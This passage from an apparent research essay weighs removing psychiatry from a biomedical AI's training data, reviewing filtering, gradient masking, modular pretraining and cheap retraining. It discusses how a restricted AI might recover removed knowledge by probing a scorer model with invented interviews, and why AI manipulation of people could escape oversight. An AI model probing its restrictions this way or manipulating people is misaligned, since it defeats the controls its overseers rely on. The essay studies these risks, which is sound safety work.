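The loss of efficiency is then C₁ / C₀. A value of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text equally well.

This does not make the filtered model 7,000 times worse, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If the loss of unfiltered models is proportional to C^(−α), then for two models trained with the same computation,

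filtered loss / unfiltered loss = (C₁ / C₀)^α.

If α is 0.05, an invented but plausible value, a 7,000-fold drop in efficiency raises the loss on medical text by 56 percent, and a 30-fold drop raises it by 19 percent.

The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the data. Token filtering also means a model isn't trained to produce medical words, so part of its higher loss may reflect how rarely it produces them rather than missing medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford added the multiple-choice and free-response tests partly for this reason.

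A similar calculation can measure the damage to retained subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) mainly study models with removable parts, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. Each filtered model had 800 million parameters and learned from general material (web pages, computer code and scientific papers) and at most one of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On the general material, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model given 99 percent as much training, so filtering reduced training efficiency by about 1 percent.

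Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In larger models, filtering did more damage to knowledge of the removed subjects, but the damage to the retained ones stayed small. However, the four specialist subjects together had only about 1 percent as much text as the general material, so removing them would probably do less harm than removing a whole branch of medicine.

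### Nearly the reverse of removing psychiatry

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on the topics in medical exams. Their definition covers neurology but not psychiatry or psychology, so their filter removed much of what a restricted biomedical AI is supposed to keep.

| Subject | Rathi and Radford's filter | Middle exclusion | Wide exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human physiology | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
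| Drugs for physical disease | Removes | Keeps | Keeps, except behavioral measures |
| Neurology | Removes | Keeps, except psychiatric symptoms | Also removes cognitive neurology |
| Psychiatry and mental illness | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
| Social and personality psychology | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
| Animal behavior | Keeps | Keeps | Removes |

The experiment therefore shows how losing neurology and most of the rest of medicine affects what a model knows about other subjects. A developer who wants to remove psychiatry needs to know how that would affect neurology. The effects could differ, because one subject may depend on another more than the reverse. For example, a model can't learn to recognize frontotemporal dementia without knowing about apathy and impulsiveness, but it can learn what personality researchers mean by neuroticism without any brain anatomy.

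The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model kept its knowledge of psychology. MMLU's non-science questions normally include two psychology subjects, but Rathi and Radford report a single score for the whole group. That score did not fall, which mildly suggests that removing a model's knowledge of neurology can leave its knowledge of psychology intact.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their smallest models. After token filtering, these classifiers could separate medical text from other text about as well as before, but they were worse at telling neurology articles from articles on infectious disease. An AI trained without psychiatry might similarly recognize that a patient's complaint was psychiatric but be unable to tell whether it suggested depression or psychosis. It could then ask for help but not say how urgent the problem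 was.

### Botulism and bullying

Rathi and Radford print four of their models' answers to five randomly chosen health questions. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning by bacterial toxins. The unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause. A token-filtered model, which was trained on text containing medical words but not trained to predict them, answered: "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism." The model trained with placeholders gave cell division as the cause. Its answer to a question about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, recommended approaching therapy with empathy.

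These answers might suggest that the filtered models used psychology, which the filter had kept, to fill gaps in their medical knowledge. An AI trained without psychiatry might then do the opposite and explain a patient's hallucinations as an eye disease. This would be worse than a refusal, because a doctor might believe the explanation.

But a single answer is very weak evidence. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model might give a different answer next time. Small models also make strange mistakes for other reasons. The model with document filtering had lost much less medical knowledge, yet it wrote that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. To find out whether filtered models tend to fill gaps with material from neighboring subjects, researchers would have to sort many wrong answers by subject and compare them with an unfiltered model's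 mistakes.

### Documents that mix subjects

Document filtering does more damage to biology because web pages rarely cover only one subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier found medical tokens in about 77 percent of documents. Medical tokens made up a tenth or less of the tokens in about 40 percent of all documents, and more than a tenth in 37 percent.

Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents for removal, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter discarded medical text equal to about 9 percent of the training set and the same amount of text on other subjects. Much of that other text was probably biology, because an article about cancer also explains how cells divide. The filter also kept many documents that contained a little medicine. A stricter filter would catch more of these but also discard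 more biology.

Psychiatry probably mixes with other subjects at least as much. A textbook chapter on serotonin may cover the gut, blood clotting and mood. Even a token filter that hid only the words about mood would keep the model from learning the connection between serotonin and antidepressants. The filter is meant to remove that connection, so a more accurate classifier would not preserve it.

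Classifier errors would add to the damage. When Rathi and Radford deliberately reversed some labels, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective at removing medicine. A developer can compensate by removing every token that might belong to the excluded subject. Larger models can still learn much of the retained material from the remaining text, but Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters also lowered performance overall.

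A psychiatry filter would probably have to be strict, because much of psychiatry's vocabulary is ordinary English. The word "catheter" rarely appears outside medicine, but "anxious", "depressed" and "withdrawn" appear in all kinds of text. A developer might want to remove text that uses these words to describe mental states, but they are also used in phrases like "depressed housing market" and "withdrawn troops".

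The biological weapons filter described earlier shows how much a strict filter can remove by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98 percent of the documents it targets, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flags are about the target subject.

### General knowledge after filtering

Even so, removing that much unrelated text did little measurable harm. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from the blocklist, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used more specialized text. A weaker filter used a classifier in the final stage and removed about 5 percent of the documents there.

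O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge with 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, leaving out virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. They used the two biology subjects as a separate test of harmless biology. Three other tests measured everyday reasoning and reading: choosing a sensible way to do a physical task, choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and guessing the last word of a passage. They describe the effects of filtering on these tests as minor, with no apparent overall decline outside biology.

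O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens by repeating some of the remaining text for the filtered ones. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of removing a subject, but it hides the harm from having less text. That harm matters little to a developer with hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, but it would matter more to one who relied on a small collection of trial reports, many of which mention mood or behavior.

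O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters remove a significant amount of text and could affect models in ways standard tests do not detect. They expect better classifiers to reduce this problem. Better classifiers would help with text the filter removes by mistake, but not with any knowledge that depended on the removed subject.

### Proteins without viruses

Protein models provide a cleaner test of whether one subject helps a model learn another, because databases already record which proteins come from viruses. A filter can therefore remove viral proteins with few mistakes, and any damage to what the model learns about other proteins is probably due to the missing knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden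 amino acids in protein sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any close relatives in other organisms, which together made up 4.8 percent of the sequences.

In models with 650 million parameters, this filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats. It changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.006 nats at any model size.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested two practical skills, one of which was predicting how mutations affect a protein. They scored this by the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins, but did not noticeably change it across 186 sets on other proteins.

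The other skill was predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. The largest model became 2.8 percentage points less accurate for viral proteins and 0.6 points more accurate for others. The filtered model may have improved slightly on other proteins because they made up more of the same total amount of training.

Filtering also barely reduced the benefit of model size on the retained proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins.

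These results show that a model can lose one subject without losing another, but they may not apply to subjects that overlap more. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the total increase in loss in the largest model. Knowledge of one viral family therefore seems to help a model little even with other viruses, so it isn't surprising that it also helps little with human or plant proteins.

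The evidence has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, used one type of model and stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of that type. The damage to what the model knew about viral proteins was still growing at that point, while the effect on other proteins remained small.

### What these tests can miss

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where random guessing would score 25 percent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a separate test they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. They took these precautions when testing the removed subject but not when testing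 general knowledge, where the same kind of guessing could hide damage.

An average score can also hide damage to a small part of a subject. Suppose that 2 percent of the questions in a neurology exam depend on psychiatry, and that filtering lowers a model's score on them from 70 percent to 25 percent. The overall score falls by

0.02 × (70 − 25) = 0.9 percentage points.

MMLU has about 450 questions on high-school and college biology, so the standard error of a score on them is about 2 points. A fall of 0.9 points, or about four questions, would look like noise even if the model had lost almost everything it knew about the connection between the two subjects. Those four questions might include one on whether a new drug for Parkinson's disease could cause compulsive gambling.

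The small size of the models is a more basic problem. Rathi and Radford gave multiple-choice tests only to their models with 1.8 billion parameters, because they found that the smaller ones were too weak for the tests to show any effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, but stopped training them once they scored 50 percent on the unmodified weapons test. None of these language models could have designed a clinical trial or weighed a drug's risks against its benefits, so the experiments could not show whether filtering would damage those abilities.

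Increasing a model's size could either reduce or increase the damage to the retained subjects. A larger model learns more from each text, so it may be better at recovering a retained subject from whatever the filter leaves. Rathi and Radford saw this with their strict filters. But larger models may also draw more connections between subjects, and so lose more when one is removed. The results of Roland and colleagues favor the first possibility, but only up to 5 billion parameters and only for next-token prediction.

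### Would psychiatry come out as cleanly?

The main evidence that the damage would be limited is that token filtering removed most of a model's knowledge of medicine but only slightly harmed its knowledge of biology, even though both subjects cover cells, genes and infections. Much of neurology and pharmacology, such as how clots cause strokes and how the liver breaks down drugs, is similarly independent of psychiatry. If removing psychiatry has the same effect as removing medicine did, it should do little harm to what the model knows about these subjects.

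But psychiatry also shares drugs and causes with neurology. Valproate treats both epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and amitriptyline treats both depression and nerve pain. Drugs that increase dopamine activity relieve Parkinson's disease but can cause hallucinations, and many drugs that block dopamine relieve hallucinations but can cause tremor and stiffness. A model without psychiatry could learn that a dopamine blocker makes Parkinson's worse, but not why a doctor might still prescribe one to a Parkinson's patient who is hallucinating. The protein experiment had no comparable overlap, because a model can understand what a human protein does without knowing about viral proteins.

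Overlap can also make a subject harder to remove. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with certain topics left out. A model trained without stories about deadlines still did as well on them as an unfiltered model given about 65 percent as much training, presumably because the other stories had taught it most of the same language. They warn that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method." A model that reads about Huntington's disease could likewise learn a lot about depression, and to prevent this the developer would have to remove part of neurology as well.

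Removing neighboring subjects may add little protection. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and compared two filters. One removed only biology, while the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Restoring biology to its unfiltered level took 85 million tokens of further training after the narrower filter and 92 million after the wider one, about 8 percent more. This is one comparison in a small model, but it gives reason to doubt that the wide exclusion would protect much better than the middle one.

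The middle exclusion would therefore probably have little effect on a model's average score in the rest of medicine. Most of the damage would occur where psychiatry overlaps with other subjects, including neurology, pain and drug safety. Token filtering would reduce this damage, and document filtering would probably make it considerably worse.

The estimate is much less certain if the developer also removes knowledge of people from general text, as the safety argument requires. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing toxic language. The criteria for schizophrenia are facts of this kind, but a model can learn what people want, fear and believe from novels, news reports and arguments on internet forums. Removing all of those sources would mean discarding far more than the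 8 or 9 percent of documents that O'Brien and colleagues did, and much of the model's general knowledge comes from the same texts.

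## Can the lost usefulness be recovered without restoring the knowledge?

A restricted AI can regain part of its usefulness if developers give it the results of psychiatric work without the underlying psychiatric knowledge. There are five main ways to do this. They recover different amounts of usefulness, and some reintroduce a lot of content about the mind.

| Workaround | What the restricted AI receives | Where it helps most | Mental content that returns |
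|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque labels | Codes and scores without their meanings | Genetics and trial statistics | Very little |
| Biomarkers and digital measures | EEG, sleep, movement and speech data | Early drug trials and dementia | None with EEG, some behavior with the others |
| Symptom-scoring model | Scores from a second AI | Trials and genetics | Little in the restricted AI, much more in the scorer |
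| Human psychiatrists | Targets, endpoints and decisions | Drug discovery, genetics, trials and dementia | Whatever their instructions and corrections reveal |
| Removable part | The subject itself, in one version of the model | Drug discovery, genetics, trials and dementia | All of it in that version |

No published experiment seems to have tried these on an AI trained without psychiatry, so the evidence comes from related work.

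To see how they differ, suppose a company has finished a small trial of a new antidepressant and must choose one dose for a larger trial. The figures in this example are invented.

| Daily dose | Average improvement on the MADRS | Patients with side effect 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 10.0 points | 4% |
| 10 mg | 11.5 points | 6% |
| 20 mg | 13.0 points | 9% |
| 40 mg | 13.4 points | 20% |

### Opaque labels

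A person or a simple program could replace every diagnosis, score and side effect with an opaque label before the AI receives the data. The AI would learn that outcome A improved by 13.0 points at 20 mg, but not that outcome A is depression. It could still see that the benefit levels off after 20 mg and calculate how many patients the next trial needs.

It could not choose between 20 and 40 mg. Suppose the company subtracts *w* points for each extra patient in 100 who has side effect 31. The net benefit over placebo is then

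20 mg: 3.0 − 5*w*

40 mg: 3.4 − 16*w*.

The higher dose is better only if *w* is below 0.4/11, or about 0.036. A doctor might accept that trade if side effect 31 is a dry mouth, but not if it is suicidal thoughts. The AI can calculate the threshold, but it can't estimate *w* from the code. The developer could attach a severity weight to every code, but people would have to set the weights before they knew which symptoms the drug would cause together.

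Opaque labels work best in genetics, where most of the analysis needs only codes, although any mislabeling in the data remains. They help less in drug discovery, because a code can link a disorder to a receptor without showing what a drug should do for the patient. In dementia research, the AI could use an unnamed clinical score to estimate how much a drug slows decline.

An AI could also infer a little about what a code stands for. If it knows pharmacology, it could notice that patients with a certain code usually take drugs that block the serotonin transporter. It could then connect the code to what it knows about those drugs, though it still would not know what depression is like.

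### Biomarkers and digital measures

A physical measurement could replace the rating scale, as amyloid scans partly do in Alzheimer's research. For depression, many candidate measurements come from phones, EEG and wearable sensors. In *A Sleep and Circadian Biomarker‐Based Predictive Model*, some patients wore a motion sensor on the wrist for at least 14 days. The researchers used its minute-by-minute recordings to estimate how long these patients slept and how long they took to fall asleep.

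*The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 132 studies and combined the results of 22 of them. The last column below gives the 95 percent prediction interval, the range that would probably contain the true difference in a new setting.

| Measure | Average difference in people with depression | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
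| Time to fall asleep | 4.8 minutes longer | 0 to 10 minutes longer |
| Time in bed | 32 minutes longer | 2 to 55 minutes longer |
| Total sleep | 3 minutes shorter, possibly by chance | 35 minutes shorter to 30 minutes longer |
| Physical activity | 0.71 standard deviations lower | 2.18 lower to 0.71 higher |

Even a difference of 0.71 standard deviations does not identify individuals well. If activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a person with depression will be less active than a person without it

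Φ(0.71 / √2) ≈ 69 percent

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and chance would give 50 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend combining several.

A trial also needs a measure that changes as patients recover, and the evidence for such measures is mixed. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* reports that head movement and the amount of speech correlated with changes in MADRS scores. In another study, variation in night-time heart rate correlated at 0.70 with symptom severity, but digital measures had limited ability to detect depression in the whole sample. A third study found correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 between MADRS scores and certain EEG measures. The top of that range is hard to believe, because if the MADRS has a reliability of 0.90, even a perfect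 measure of depression would have an expected correlation with it of only √0.90, or about 0.95.

EEG may be more useful for predicting who will respond to a drug. The EMBARC trial, described in *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, gave several hundred people with depression either the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo, and collected brain scans, EEG recordings, and cognitive and blood tests. Combinations of these measures and clinical features seemed to predict response modestly. *Transient frontal spectral events from EEG predict antidepressant response to sertraline* (Waller, Carpenter and Jones, 2026) used EMBARC's EEG data to predict changes in patients' depression scores, but could not reliably predict which patients would count as responders. *Neurophysiological Correlates of Neuroanatomical Dimensions in Major Depressive Disorder* suggests that the relevant EEG patterns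 differ between groups of patients, so there may be no single test for everyone.

Digital measures do have some advantages over scales. *Sleep and Activity Patterns as Transdiagnostic Behavioral Biomarkers in Psychiatry* points out that the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, does not distinguish sleeping too much from sleeping too little. A wrist sensor can make that distinction. Reiter and colleagues suggest that a wearable device could also time panic attacks, and that a phone could record how long a person with agoraphobia stays at home. But they acknowledge that digital measures have limited ability to assess the psychological features that define a diagnosis, which would include guilt and hopelessness.

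Researchers also need the old scales to validate the new measures. *The implementation of digital biomarkers in the diagnosis, treatment and monitoring* explains that they do this by comparing the new measures' results with standard clinical assessments. Even *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, which used brain scans and computer tasks to predict which antidepressant would suit each patient, took the change in depression severity as its main outcome. People could do this validation and give the restricted AI only the finished measure, but they would have to repeat the work for symptoms that the measure did not cover.

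To choose the antidepressant dose, the AI could use PET scans that show how much of the drug's target is occupied. Suppose the new drug blocks the serotonin transporter and occupies half of it at 5 mg. Then

occupancy = dose / (dose + 5),

which gives 67 percent at 10 mg, 80 percent at 20 mg and 89 percent at 40 mg. Meyer and colleagues found in 2004 that the lowest effective doses of five common antidepressants each occupied about 80 percent of the transporter, so the AI would choose 20 mg. But researchers knew which doses were effective only because earlier trials had used rating scales. For a drug with a new target, nobody would know what occupancy to aim for. Ulotaront's developers could show that 50 mg suppressed REM sleep, but this did not tell them whether that dose would relieve schizophrenia.

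Even the wide exclusion would allow PET and EEG data. Sleep and movement records are behavioral measures, so only the narrow and middle exclusions would allow them. Speech is harder to include because a recording contains what the patient said. A developer could extract pitch, speed and pauses and discard the words, but this would remove much of what an interviewer uses to judge mood.

### A separate model that scores symptoms

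Another option is to keep the rating scale and have a second, smaller AI apply it. This model would read each patient interview, score the ten MADRS items and pass only the numbers to the restricted AI. The scoring seems feasible, since the small model that Fodor and colleagues trained differed from expert reviewers by about 3 points on average.

The restricted AI would receive very little information about each patient. Ten items with seven possible scores have 7¹⁰ combinations, so one assessment contains at most

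log₂(7¹⁰) ≈ 28 bits.

A scorer that reads the many thousands of words in a 40-minute interview transcript needs a model of people, but it would have little opportunity to manipulate anyone if it could only output ten numbers. The developer would also have to prevent the restricted AI from sending the scorer invented interviews. With enough attempts, the restricted AI could learn which words make a person sound depressed or cheerful, and so recover some of the removed knowledge.

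In the dose example, the scorer's error could vary with the dose. If 40 mg makes patients drowsy, they may speak slowly and give short answers, which the scorer could score as signs of depression. The drug would then appear less effective at 40 mg than it is. Subtracting the placebo result would not remove this error, and the restricted AI would have no interviews to check. Human raters could detect the error by scoring a sample of patients at each dose.

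The same approach could help genetics more than it helps trials. A scorer could read detailed health records or interviews and apply strict criteria for depression to far more people than clinicians could assess, so researchers would rely less on brief self-reports. In dementia research, it could rate interviews about memory and daily life. It would help less in drug discovery, because a company chooses the target before it has any patients to interview. A system that scores videos of mice could be used there instead, as SmartCube was in the search for ulotaront.

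### Psychiatrists who set the target and read the result

A psychiatrist can supply the judgments that codes, sensors and scores leave out. If side effect 31 is mild nausea that usually passes within a week, the psychiatrist might set *w* at 0.02. The net benefit is then 2.90 points at 20 mg and 3.08 at 40 mg, so the company should choose the higher dose. If it is severe agitation and *w* is 0.1, the net benefits are 2.5 and 1.8, and the lower dose is better. The psychiatrist could also check whether the extra improvement at 40 mg came only from better sleep. The AI would still predict blood levels, check for drug interactions and calculate the size of the trial.

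Similar arrangements would work in other fields. Psychiatrists could choose a drug's target, decide which definition of depression a genetic study should use, or help neurologists judge whether delaying dementia by five months is worth the risks of treatment. Companies already divide some of their work this way. The developers of DSP-1181, for example, chose its target themselves.

This arrangement is less useful when nobody knows that a question needs asking. A psychiatrist could have explained why fewer hallucinations in an Alzheimer's trial of xanomeline mattered for schizophrenia, but an AI without that knowledge, searching thousands of abandoned drugs, would have had no basis for flagging the report for one. If the psychiatrist had to read every report, the AI would save little time.

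Psychiatrists' instructions also contain information about the mind. From a request to ignore improvement in sleep, the AI can learn that sleep can improve without the depression lifting. Corrections are a greater risk. If the developer trains the AI on which proposals psychiatrists approve or reject, it will learn to predict their approval, the ability that most concerned Kumar and Garrabrant. The developer can avoid much of this problem by acting on the corrections without training the AI on them.

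### Putting psychiatry in a removable part

A developer could instead teach the model psychiatry but confine most of that knowledge to a part that can be switched off. One way to do this is selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed. A gradient specifies how each of the model's parameters should change after a training example, and masking sets some of those changes to zero. The method has five steps:

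1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the larger of the two main experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. When a text is labeled as the unwanted subject, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved part learns from them.
3. When a text is confidently labeled as something else, the developer switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
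4. The remaining text trains the whole model in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

This method still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, unlabeled texts on the same subject mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they removed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. This tolerance for missing labels would be valuable for psychiatry, which often appears in passing in texts about other subjects.

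The larger experiment compared masking with the two Wikipedia filters described earlier. The table shows the loss of training efficiency relative to an unfiltered model. A loss of 38 percent means the unfiltered model could have done as well with 38 percent less computation.

| Subject tested | Filter for biology | Filter for biology and related sciences | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
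| Biology | About 95% | About 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | 10% gain | 15% gain | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained with the same computation on a larger amount of general text. Masking removed the most knowledge of biology, but it did over five times as much damage to related subjects as the narrower filter. Shilov and colleagues still prefer masking, because at any given level of performance on the related subjects it left less knowledge of biology. For a biomedical AI, though, the related subjects would include neurology and pharmacology. A developer with accurate labels might therefore do better with a narrow filter.

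Roland and colleagues use a different design, called modular pretraining. They add a small module to the main network for each specialist subject. General text trains the main network, sometimes with a random module active, so that the network learns to work with or without a module. Specialist text passes through the main network and the module for its subject. The module always learns from this text, while the main network learns from only some of it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off.

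The main test of modular pretraining used a network of 800 million parameters, with a module of about 49 million parameters for each of the four specialist subjects in the filtering comparison. With one training run, it performed about as well as five separately filtered models on both the retained and the removed subjects. Results were similar from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the text had no labels, modular pretraining removed more knowledge than filtering did. The filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model given 85 percent as much training, compared with 60 percent for the modular model. Modular pretraining slightly worsened performance on general text.

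Both methods require training a model from scratch, but many biomedical developers start from an existing one. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose a method for existing models that contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. They compare how often the model uses each expert for the unwanted subject and for general text, and copy the experts whose use rises most for the unwanted subject. They then train the copies on that subject and the originals on everything else, and delete the copies. In one model, this lowered accuracy on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Further ordinary training raised accuracy on the weapons test from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 78.3 percent for the best of the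 older methods for erasing knowledge.

### Two versions from one training run

With a removable part, a developer could train one model and offer two versions. An approved team running a depression trial would use the version with psychiatry, and everyone else would use the version without it. The approved version could choose the antidepressant dose directly because it could interpret the scores and side effects. With four modules that switch on and off separately, modular pretraining could offer 2⁴, or 16, versions.

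Better performance in the full version can mean weaker removal in the reduced version. With Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, the full version was poor at biology, with an 85 percent loss of training efficiency, because so little of the model could learn the subject. Looser settings cut that loss to 30 percent, but the loss after removal was then 88 percent, so the reduced version kept more biology than a filtered model would.

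These methods are also meant for a different danger. Restricting virology to approved users makes sense if the main risk is misuse. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what the AI itself might do, which checking users' credentials does not address. The version for approved users would still have a detailed model of people. Offering two versions would limit where that version runs and make it easier to monitor, but would not make it less able to manipulate its users.

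The amount of text is another problem. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the Wikipedia text, and Roland and colleagues' four specialist subjects together made up about 1 percent of theirs. A module for psychiatry might be about as manageable as those. A module for everything a model learns about people would have to cover novels, news and ordinary conversation, which might leave the main network too little text to learn language well.

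### What the AI could work out anyway

A restricted AI might infer some psychology from the material it keeps. The protocol for the antidepressant trial would include a placebo group and raters who do not know each patient's dose. From this design, a capable AI could infer that patients sometimes improve because they expect to, and that raters' hopes can affect the scores they give. A drug label with a warning for families to watch for unusual behavior implies that patients may not notice it themselves. The AI would also learn from users' questions what they want and which answers satisfy them.

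*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris, without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related work in which models described behavior they had learned from examples alone. However, the model in the city experiment presumably already knew about Paris. An AI that had never read about depression might find the pattern in the data but be unable to connect it to anything else.

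*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that several models were poor at combining separate facts from their training, mainly because they had trouble retrieving those facts. This gives only limited reassurance, because the models are now more than two years old and Hu and colleagues describe language models as strong at reasoning about information in a prompt, where a trial protocol or a user's question would usually appear.

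### Teaching the subject again

Anyone with access to a model's parameters may be able to teach it a removed subject cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models further on viral proteins and restored almost all of the lost performance. The computation for the largest, 3-billion-parameter model cost less than $80. They estimate that restoring the removed knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than $100.

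These figures leave out the cost of collecting suitable data, but psychiatric papers and manuals are easy to find. The figures were higher for larger protein models, so they could be much higher for a leading general model. Restoring a broad understanding of people would probably also take more text than restoring a set of facts. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after its main training may work less well than including it from the start.

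A developer can control this kind of retraining if it keeps the model's parameters private. If it releases them, a company that wants help choosing an antidepressant dose could train the model on psychiatry, giving it much of the knowledge the developer tried to exclude.

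## Does the loss make a restricted design uncompetitive?

A company would teach a restricted AI psychiatry only if the AI was already worth having. That depends on what it costs to build, which Hubinger calls training competitiveness, and how it compares with the alternatives, which he calls performance competitiveness. Training looks like the bigger obstacle. A restricted AI could keep most of its usefulness in medicine, but its developer could not start from an existing general model, while rivals can sell their general models for life-science work at almost no extra training cost.

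### STEM AI

Hubinger applied both standards to STEM AI, the model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. The developer also uses transparency tools, which examine a model's computations, to check that it is not processing information about other subjects. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger expects such a model to be less able to trick people.

A model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about excluded ones. Hubinger therefore suggests that the developer also try to prevent the model from running any internal search for the best way to reach a goal, or make sure that it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's later consequences.

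In 2020 Hubinger left open whether a model confined to science would be competitive to train, because he thought that would depend on how hard scientific problems turned out to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He was more worried about whether its performance would be competitive, because it might have far fewer uses. But he thought such a model could bring larger economic gains than any other advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding, and might help cure major illnesses. A developer who mainly wanted those benefits could accept the restriction, at least if the illnesses it hoped to cure were not mental disorders.

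STEM AI would be poor at helping to make later AI systems safe, a task that matters a great deal to Hubinger. Its safety comes from not thinking about people, so it could not study how to align an AI with them. It might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making AI any safer.

### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

In a 2021 debate with Shah about human models, Garrabrant argued that developers might be able to train an AI to do powerful scientific work without modeling people, that this might be safer, and that such an AI might be enough to save the world. He did not think all of this was likely, but thought it deserved attention because he was pessimistic about the alternatives.

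By then, his main reason had become oversight. He thought people might learn to tell when an AI is thinking about people rather than physics, but he had little hope that they could tell whether it was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on modeling people at all gives overseers a clearer rule to check.

Shah agreed that some tasks, such as sales, require more modeling of people than physics does, and that this brings an AI closer to manipulation. But he thought it would be much easier for an AI to learn good reasoning from people than to discover it through long trial and error, as evolution did.

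He also wanted people to give an AI feedback on how it reaches its answers, as well as whether they are right. During the debate, he accepted that this feedback reveals a lot about the people who give it. A developer who withholds it to keep the AI ignorant of people can reward only results, which makes the AI harder to oversee because it may reach those results by reasoning that nobody has checked.

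If a biomedical AI recommends a dose, a trial will eventually show whether the dose works, but a pharmacologist might point out immediately that the AI has ignored the patients who dropped out. Training the AI on that comment would improve its reasoning and also teach it what pharmacologists look for.

Shah thought that excluding human models would be safer for systems somewhat smarter than people, but more dangerous for vastly smarter ones. A system with its own goals might seek more resources, find that people controlled them, and learn about those people very quickly. He and Garrabrant both expected excluding human models to fail, but they disagreed about whether the usual approach, which uses human feedback, had a better chance.

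Leading AI models have since moved further from STEM AI, because they learn from a large part of the internet before their developers adapt them to science. The filtering experiments show that a developer can still train a model from scratch on selected text. This counts against the objection that the shift has ended any prospect of an AI that stays inside a scientific sandbox unless AI development changes dramatically. But a developer who trains from scratch has to give up the general models that everyone else starts from.

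### Can a model learn from biomedical text alone?

The best result for biomedical-only training is several years old. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained a model, PubMedBERT, on 14 million PubMed abstracts. They compared it with a model trained first on Wikipedia and books and then on PubMed, using the same vocabulary and the same amount of computation. PubMedBERT averaged 81.2 across six kinds of biomedical task and the other model averaged 80.0, so the general text brought no benefit.

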